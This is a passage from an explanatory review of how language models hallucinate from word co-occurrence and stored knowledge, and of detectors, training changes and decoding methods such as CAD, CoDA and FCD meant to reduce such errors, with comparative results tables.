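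If 100 articles mention the person in a question, 300 mention the answer and 40 mention both, J is 40/360, or 0.11. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by this value.

The experiments covered GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Stated confidence rose with J, and so did agreement between the ten answers. For the two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the experiments also tested perplexity, entropy, attention scores and linear probes. All of these became less accurate as J rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest J.

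One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. J between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times its value for the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this general association overrode the fact about Adve, which the model had probably seen in training. But the wrong answer also had a higher J with Adve's own name (0.0006 against 0.0002), so her profession may not have triggered the error.

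The rise in confidence is weak evidence of a problem, because co-occurrence often indicates a right answer. Ni and colleagues correctly classified most answers about films and songs by counting shared Wikipedia articles. The confidence averages appear to include both right and wrong answers, so a model should be more confident in the group with more right answers. The fall in AUROC is better evidence, because AUROC compares right and wrong answers within the same group. The groups may still differ in other ways, such as the kinds of question they contain.

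J is a poor substitute for the surname correlation because no article links Irina Belkov to Russia, so her name and the wrong answer would have a J of zero even though the surname pattern is strong. J also depends on how common each term is. If all five articles about an obscure footballer mention Spain, but 200,000 articles mention Spain, J is only 0.000025. The SimpleQA results are therefore evidence about detectors and the direct associations that Kang and Choi studied, but they do not replicate the surname experiment on a larger model.

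### Detectors on the scientist questions

TrapQA is a test with real people and clear right answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu and colleagues applied several detectors to Llama 3.1 8B's choices between similar scientists. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528 on the full set, almost the same as guessing. Probes and related methods that use internal states scored between 0.569 and 0.657.

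Checking the model's answer against the full profiles of both scientists raised the score to 0.987, which shows that the errors are easy to find with the right evidence. Semantic entropy had no access to the profiles, so comparing the two scores is not fair. But anyone who has the profiles could put them in the prompt instead, and the larger models made few or no errors when the profiles were included.

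Stated confidence was more informative in some of the larger models. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low thinking gave an average confidence of 97 when it was right and 76 when it was wrong, and GPT-5.2 at high thinking gave 91 and 81. DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 in both cases, so its stated confidence was of little use for spotting errors.

Tong and colleagues propose a detector that changes the question instead of measuring confidence in the original answer. It finds the keyword that most strongly affects the model's choice between two candidates, then removes it and measures how the remaining keywords affect the choice.

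In the earlier example about musicians, suppose the model wrongly chooses Eric Clapton because of the words "Warner Bros. Records". Without those words, the condition that excludes people associated with the All-Stars can take effect, and the model may switch to Rod Stewart. If the model had correctly chosen Stewart because of that condition, removing "All-Stars" would leave only a record company that fits both men, so the model should become unsure instead of switching firmly to Clapton. A classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish these two patterns.

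The table compares this method with others on Llama 3.1 8B. The "facts known" column covers scientist questions where separate checks showed the model knew the relevant facts.

| Detector | TriviaQA | School maths (GSM8K) | All scientist questions | Scientist questions, facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.580 | 0.593 |
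| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Probe on middle layers | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| Keyword removal | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.794 | 0.910 |
| Comparison with evidence on both candidates | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.987 | 0.926 |

On the scientist questions, keyword removal was the best method that did not use the profiles, but SelfCheckGPT and the middle-layer probe did better on school maths. Keyword removal also reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings after training only on scientists, so it had not simply learned which scientists lead to errors. But it requires labelled answers for training, access to the model's embeddings, a second candidate answer and many model runs per question. Tong and colleagues reduce the number of runs by testing only the most promising keywords, with little loss of accuracy.

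Tong and colleagues explain the differences between columns by matching detectors to causes. Disagreement between answers should reveal missing knowledge and unstable reasoning, outside evidence should reveal wrong knowledge, and keyword removal should reveal distraction by something in the prompt. The scientist questions fit this account, because keyword removal worked better when the model knew the facts. The TriviaQA results don't fit, because keyword removal achieved its highest score there even though they attributed few of the errors to distraction. The classifier must also be using some other sign of error.

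The method would probably not solve the surname problem. If the model has no record of a person, removing the surname cannot reveal the right answer. Even for Belkov, whose nationality was in the training text, the surname triggers "Russian" but is also part of the name the model needs to recall the right fact.

Other recent detectors use signs of uncertainty that the usual measures miss. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) considered only answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between repeated answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy in the final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Some uncertainty therefore remained in the probabilities of the other tokens, though not enough to identify errors reliably.

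Another approach is to use a second model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under another, without labelled answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even when a model answered consistently, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. This should work well when models make different mistakes, as the small models in the *HACK* experiments mostly did. It is less promising for common surname patterns, because a second model trained on similar web text may also give "Russian" a high probability.

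## Remedies in training, decoding and supplied evidence

A detector may flag "Russian" as a doubtful answer about Irina Belkov's nationality, but it cannot supply the correct answer, "Uruguayan". To prevent such errors, developers can change what a model learns or how the program chooses each token, and users can change what they put in the prompt.

### Changing the fine-tuning data

If frequent word pairs crowd out rare ones, removing some of the frequent pairs might help. Kang and Choi ranked the facts for each relation by the share of the subject's documents that contain the answer, then removed the top 10%, 30% or 50% before fine-tuning GPT-J. They fine-tuned another copy after removing the same number of facts at random. When half the facts were removed, the first copy did better than the second on rare facts and worse on frequent ones.

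The copy fine-tuned on the filtered half did better on rare facts, but this is weak evidence that filtering reduced the bias, because Kang and Choi scored both copies on the full original training set. The filtered half contained nearly all the rare facts and the random half contained about half of them, so the first copy may have done better because it had seen about twice as many. On facts outside the fine-tuning set, the two copies did about equally well at every frequency.

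Focusing training on rare facts may even do harm. *PRISM: Probability Reallocation with In-Span Masking* (2026), which is unrelated to the *PRISM* benchmark, cites research in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts led models to neglect subject-specific cues and give plausible but generic answers.

Changing how the text presents a fact was more effective. When Zhang and colleagues used passages in the Copperton experiment that only implied each fact, the smaller Llama model became far better at combining facts. It also improved from 53% to 98% on reversed questions, such as which city is famous for its lion. This remedy reduces reliance on co-occurrence, but someone must already know the facts and write suitable passages about them.

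*KSHSeek* describes a pruning method to reduce the shortcuts a model learns from unrelated datasets with similar wording. The researchers trained small models on questions about science, finance, basketball and general trivia. One model answered "adrenal and pancreatic gland" when the right answer was "accessory organs", and "gland" appeared in similar rows of the trivia data. For each row in one dataset, the method lists the 50 rows in each other dataset that share the most words with it. It then deletes some of the rows that appear most often in these lists or have the highest similarity.

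In the test on science questions, pruning removed only about 0.5% of the other three datasets. Shortcut errors fell by 6.5% in a fine-tuned model with 774 million parameters, but the method did little for one with 124 million. The larger model's answers barely improved overall, with their average word overlap with the correct answers rising from 0.622 to 0.625. The error count is also uncertain because it includes answers with a word that is missing from the question and its context but present in similar rows elsewhere, which does not prove that those rows caused the error.

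Developers can reduce parametric knowledge bias by fine-tuning a model on counterfactual passages, which contradict what it learned in pretraining. If the passage says that the US fought Taiwan in World War I and the expected answer is "Taiwan", recalling "Germany" raises the loss and copying from the passage lowers it. When Longpre and colleagues did this with T5, it almost stopped answering from memory on the questions used for fine-tuning. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) lists two main families of remedies for knowledge conflicts: fine-tuning for faithfulness to the context and changes to decoding. Counterfactual passages are easy to produce, but training on them rewards copying even when the passage is absurd, so the model doesn't learn to reject false passages.

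### Pre-training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the pre-training text with labels such as PERSON184, using the same label each time a name recurred in a document. They left dates and numbers unchanged. The model could therefore learn how people write about a finance minister, but not who holds the office in a particular country. When someone asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the evidence, then restores them in the answer.

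A model trained this way would have no memory of Ilse Brandt to compete with the article about Marek Olin. It also could not infer Belkov's nationality from her surname, because its input would not include the surname. The model could still rely on other cues, such as negation and word overlap.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text contained names. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and were also fine-tuned for each test. In one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, removing names cut closed-book accuracy on the LAMA facts from 33.8% to 3.7%.

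Given Wikipedia passages found by a search program, the nameless models did better than their counterparts. In a pair trained on 10 billion tokens, the nameless model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions and 63.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 35.7 and 52.8 for its counterpart, relative gains of 26% and 20%. On FEVER, which tests whether a model can check claims against evidence, it scored 84.2 compared with 79.6, a gain of 6%. The FEVER gain was larger when the search had missed the right evidence (from 54.3 to 62.7) than when it had found it (from 86.1 to 89.4). The nameless model had so few stored facts that it can hardly have filled the gap from memory, so it must have relied on partial evidence or on cues in the questions.

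Replacing only some of the names gave intermediate results. The table shows average scores for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Pre-training text | Questions with evidence | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| All names kept | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of the recognised names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| All names kept, then further training with names replaced | 46.8 | 28.5 |

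The last row is the most useful for developers. Further training on text without names produced about three quarters of the gain on questions with evidence, while closed-book accuracy fell by only about a sixth. Models may therefore be able to learn to use evidence better without forgetting most facts, though some of the gain could come from the extra training itself.

The labels may also make the task easier. A label such as PERSON184 shows that the missing name belongs to a person, which helps with a "who" question, and the standard models lacked this hint. When Cohen and colleagues tested a nameless model on text with real names, its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, though its scores on four other tests changed by less than two points. It is also unclear whether the results would hold at commercial scale. OLMo-7B, for example, was trained on more than 100 times as much text as the study's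 largest run.

### Amplifying the effect of the context

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change how the program picks tokens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which runs the model twice for each token, once with the supplied text and once without. It scores each candidate by

(1 + a) × logit with context − a × logit without context.

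A logit is a candidate's score before the program converts the scores to probabilities. The number a sets the method's strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the Varenian article lowers the probability of "Brandt" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "Olin" from 0.1 to 0.4. "Brandt" is still more likely, so the model would usually give the wrong answer. In terms of probabilities, CAD gives each name the weight

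(probability with context)^(1 + a) / (probability without context)^a.

With a = 1, this is 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for "Brandt" and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "Olin". Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 0.2 for "Brandt" and 0.8 for "Olin". With a = 0.5, "Olin" is still more likely, but its probability is only 0.62.

Shi and colleagues set CAD's parameter a to 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions with names swapped in the passages, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the original passages, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, so the model had been using the passages poorly even without a conflict. FLAN-T5, which had already trained on Natural Questions, gained much less. The accuracy of its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on swapped passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original ones. CAD probably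 also helps less, and can do more harm, in recent models that already follow most passages.

CAD can break a correct answer because it favours whatever the passage made more likely, and a passage hardly changes the probability of an answer the model already knew. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B who plays Zoey in *I Love You, Man*, and supplied a passage that named Rashida Jones in the role of Zooey Rice. Ordinary decoding correctly gave the actress's name, but CAD gave the character's. For example, if "Rashida Jones" had a probability of 0.7 with and without the passage, while "Zooey Rice" rose from 0.02 to 0.2, their weights at a = 1 would be 0.7 and 2.0, so CAD would favour the wrong name.

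### Amplifying a neglected word

CAD needs a separate passage to remove, but in overshadowing the neglected detail is often a single word in the question. To amplify such words, Zhang and colleagues, the team behind the log-linear law, designed CoDA. Their example asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model answers "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. CoDA works as follows:

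1. It hides part of the prompt, such as "African", and computes the next-token probabilities with and without it.
2. In each version, it keeps only candidates with at least 1% of the probability of the leading candidate.
3. For candidates that pass in both versions, it computes log(probability with the word / probability without it) and adds up the negative values.
4. It adds a reward for candidates that pass only when the word is present. If the total is positive, it treats the hidden word as overshadowed. Otherwise it tries hiding another part.
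5. It then ranks the candidates by the log ratio from step 3 instead of by probability. For candidates that passed only with the word, it uses a substitute for the missing probability.

Suppose the model gives "Bengio" a probability of 0.50 with "African" in the prompt and 0.60 without it, and gives a Nigerian researcher's name 0.10 and 0.01. The log ratios are −0.18 and 2.30, so the Nigerian researcher ranks first, even though "Bengio" is five times as likely in ordinary decoding. Without the cutoff in step 2, the final ranking would ignore how likely an answer is.

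Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Mistral had the largest gain on their own overshadowing test, 27.9 percentage points (from 21.6% to 49.5%). Llama had the largest gains on the other two tests, with 18.3 points on NQ-Swap (from 8.5% to 26.8%) and 13.1 on MemoTrap (from 28.8% to 41.9%), which asks for familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings. Even with CoDA, Llama got nearly three quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong.

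Asking Llama to reason step by step also raised its NQ-Swap score, to 19.2%. Choosing the most consistent of several answers barely helped, at 9.4%, as we would expect if the same association misleads the model every time. The comparison did not include CAD, the closest alternative for questions with passages. CoDA also became less effective as the popular facts became more dominant and overshadowing grew stronger.

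Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often do not provide. Developers could build the methods into their own systems, but most users cannot apply them.

### When the context is false

Neither method can check whether the context is true. If the article about Olin were a hoax, the same calculation would replace the correct answer, "Brandt", with "Olin".

Suppose a remedy makes a model switch from memory to the passage in a share d of all knowledge conflicts, regardless of which is right. If the passage is right in a share q of the conflicts and memory is right in the others, accuracy changes by

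d(2q − 1).

With d = 0.10, accuracy rises by 8 points if the passage is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and falls by 2 points if it is right only 40% of the time (q = 0.4). Tests with swapped passages can't show this loss because they always count the passage as right (q = 1).

FaithEval, one of the tests in Lee and colleagues' comparison, uses passages that support false answers and gives a model a point for choosing them. Averaged over six models, CAD raised the score from 63.6% to 73.7%. The models followed the context more often, but anyone who took their answers as facts would receive about ten more false ones per hundred questions.

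This is more pronounced in the nameless models, because they have almost no remembered facts to set against a passage. They did decline to answer more often (19% of Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the standard model), which helps when evidence is missing but not when it is false and convincing. Remedies that strengthen memory instead make a model ignore more true passages, as Wu and colleagues found with GPT-4o in ClashEval.

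### Adjusting the balance case by case

Several newer methods vary the strength of the correction by question or token. AdaCAD (2025) applies a stronger correction when the predictions with and without context differ more. The method in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflicts from attention patterns and adjusts the correction to their severity.

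Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, proposed a method that usually chooses one prediction instead of mixing them:

1. If the two predictions are similar and the one without context is decisive, the program uses the one without context.
2. Otherwise, if the prediction with context is decisive, the program uses that.
3. If neither condition holds, the program uses a contrastive method similar to CAD.

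The program treats two predictions as similar if their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is at most 0.3. It counts a prediction as decisive if the gap between its two most likely tokens is at least 0.30 without context or 0.05 with context. The third step applied to only 1 to 2% of tokens.

Tao and Agrawal tested it on questions with misleading passages, which contain a plausible but wrong detail, such as a year close to the correct one. They also tested it on questions with helpful passages, and the model could not answer most of these questions from memory. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, and the second is the percentage that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

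| Method | Misleading passage | Helpful passage | Swapped name (NQ-Swap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 44.0 / 58.4 | 7.1 / 27.0 | 0.1 / 5.9 |
| Passage, ordinary decoding | 36.4 / 57.8 | 43.9 / 82.8 | 51.8 / 64.8 |
| CAD | 26.6 / 29.8 | 43.0 / 76.6 | 51.1 / 71.0 |
| AdaCAD | 30.4 / 54.8 | 61.4 / 89.9 | 62.6 / 73.0 |
| No-Worse CAD | 46.0 / 62.2 | 63.2 / 90.2 | 68.8 / 73.0 |

With misleading passages, CAD did the most damage by exact match and by far the most under the judge's scoring. The harm from ordinary decoding is less certain because it almost disappears under the judge's scoring. The original method may have given longer answers that contained the right fact without matching the reference. No-Worse CAD did best or tied for first in every column, though its lead over AdaCAD is small under the judge's scoring when the passage was helpful or had a swapped name.

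The Varenian example shows a weakness in the program's first step. The article lowered the probability of "Brandt" from 0.9 to 0.6, which gives a divergence of only about 0.06, while the gap between the two names without the article is 0.8. The program would therefore discard the article and answer "Brandt". It treats a passage that only partly changes the prediction as uninformative, although many cases of parametric knowledge bias involve such a partial change. A false passage that changes the prediction completely would pass to the second step.

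Results from Lee and colleagues fit this concern. On their tests, No-Worse CAD's overall average was only about 0.2 points above ordinary decoding. Their own method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), keeps its strengths fixed but separates two things that CAD removes together: the passage and the instruction to use it. FCD scores each candidate by

ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ_E),

where ℓ is the candidate's log-probability given the full prompt. ℓ_D is the log-probability when the prompt instead tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and ℓ_E is the log-probability with a passage from an unrelated question.

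Lee and colleagues gave the instruction more weight because it matters mainly when the passage conflicts with the model's memory. When they replaced the swapped passages with the original ones, the typical effect of the instruction fell by 59%, while that of the passage fell by 31%. Amplifying the instruction should therefore interfere less than amplifying the passage when passage and memory agree.

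The table shows average scores for six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. "Conflicting" passages contradict the facts, and models score higher for following them. The researchers did not use ConFiQA, another set of conflicting passages, to choose the strengths.

| Method | Conflicting passages | Ordinary passages | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60.3 | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
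| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 65.7 |
| Changing only the passage | 66.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 |
| Changing only the instruction | 66.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 | 70.3 |

FCD got almost all of CAD's benefit without its loss on ordinary passages. It made 3.7% of previously correct answers to ordinary passages wrong, compared with 7.1% for CAD. FCD takes about three times as much computation as ordinary decoding.

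FCD reduces the damage that following the context does to answers on which the passage and the model's memory agree. However, a higher score on conflicting passages still means that the model accepts more false statements. On FaithEval, the score with FCD rose from 63.6% to 70.0%. Lee and colleagues advise checking passages from outside sources before using FCD.

### Changing the prompt

Users without access to token probabilities can still tell the model which source to follow. Lee and colleagues tried a stricter instruction to follow the passage even if it contradicts the model's knowledge. This raised the average score on NQ-Swap from 56.9 to 60.3 with ordinary decoding, and FCD raised it by another 6.5 points. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it should match the user's view of the document. Someone who wants to know whether a pasted article is accurate should not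 instruct the model to follow it over its own knowledge.

Retrieval is the best-tested remedy for missing or outdated facts. In Tao and Agrawal's tests, supplying passages raised Llama 3.1 70B's judged accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 24% to 82%. Retrieval also helps when a model has stored a fact but does not use it, as the supplied profiles did with similar scientists in TrapQA. But retrieval alone can't fix a model that ignores a correct article, and poor passages can introduce new errors. Tao and Agrawal found that misleading passages caused GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini to get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without passages.

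A search tool helps only if the model uses it. In a test by Cohen and colleagues, the standard model ran a search on 41% of the questions in Natural Questions and gave unsupported answers to 21.5%, while the nameless model ran a search on 56% and gave unsupported answers to 13.2%. Parametric knowledge may therefore make a model less likely to search for evidence, though a developer could require a search for certain questions.

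Another proposal is to state the decisive condition first, for example by starting the car-wash question with the need to wash the car instead of the distance. The support for this is indirect. In the overshadowing experiments, the relative hallucination rate rose with the ratio of the whole question's length to the length of its distinguishing part. If the logarithmic law held exactly, halving that ratio would lower the rate by about 6 points. This supports cutting unnecessary details or describing the condition more fully, but the law does not include word order, and the effect of document order differed between models.

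A user or program can also check an answer by asking separately about the facts it depends on. Dhuliawala and colleagues reported in 2023 that one such method, Chain-of-Verification, reduces hallucinations. The probes in TrapQA give a rough estimate of how much such checks could help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking answered both probes correctly for 61% of the questions it got wrong. Using those answers to overrule its choices would have cut the error rate from 23.9% to about 9.4%. The real figure would be slightly higher, because wrong answers to both probes could overturn a correct choice.

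That estimate assumes that the decisive fact has already been identified, as it would be in TrapQA but often would not be in ordinary use. The questions also have to avoid the original trigger. For the Varenian article, a question could ask who took over the ministry on Tuesday, without mentioning "finance minister" or "Varenia". For Belkov, every useful question has to include her name, so the surname could mislead the model again, and a page about her would be a better check.
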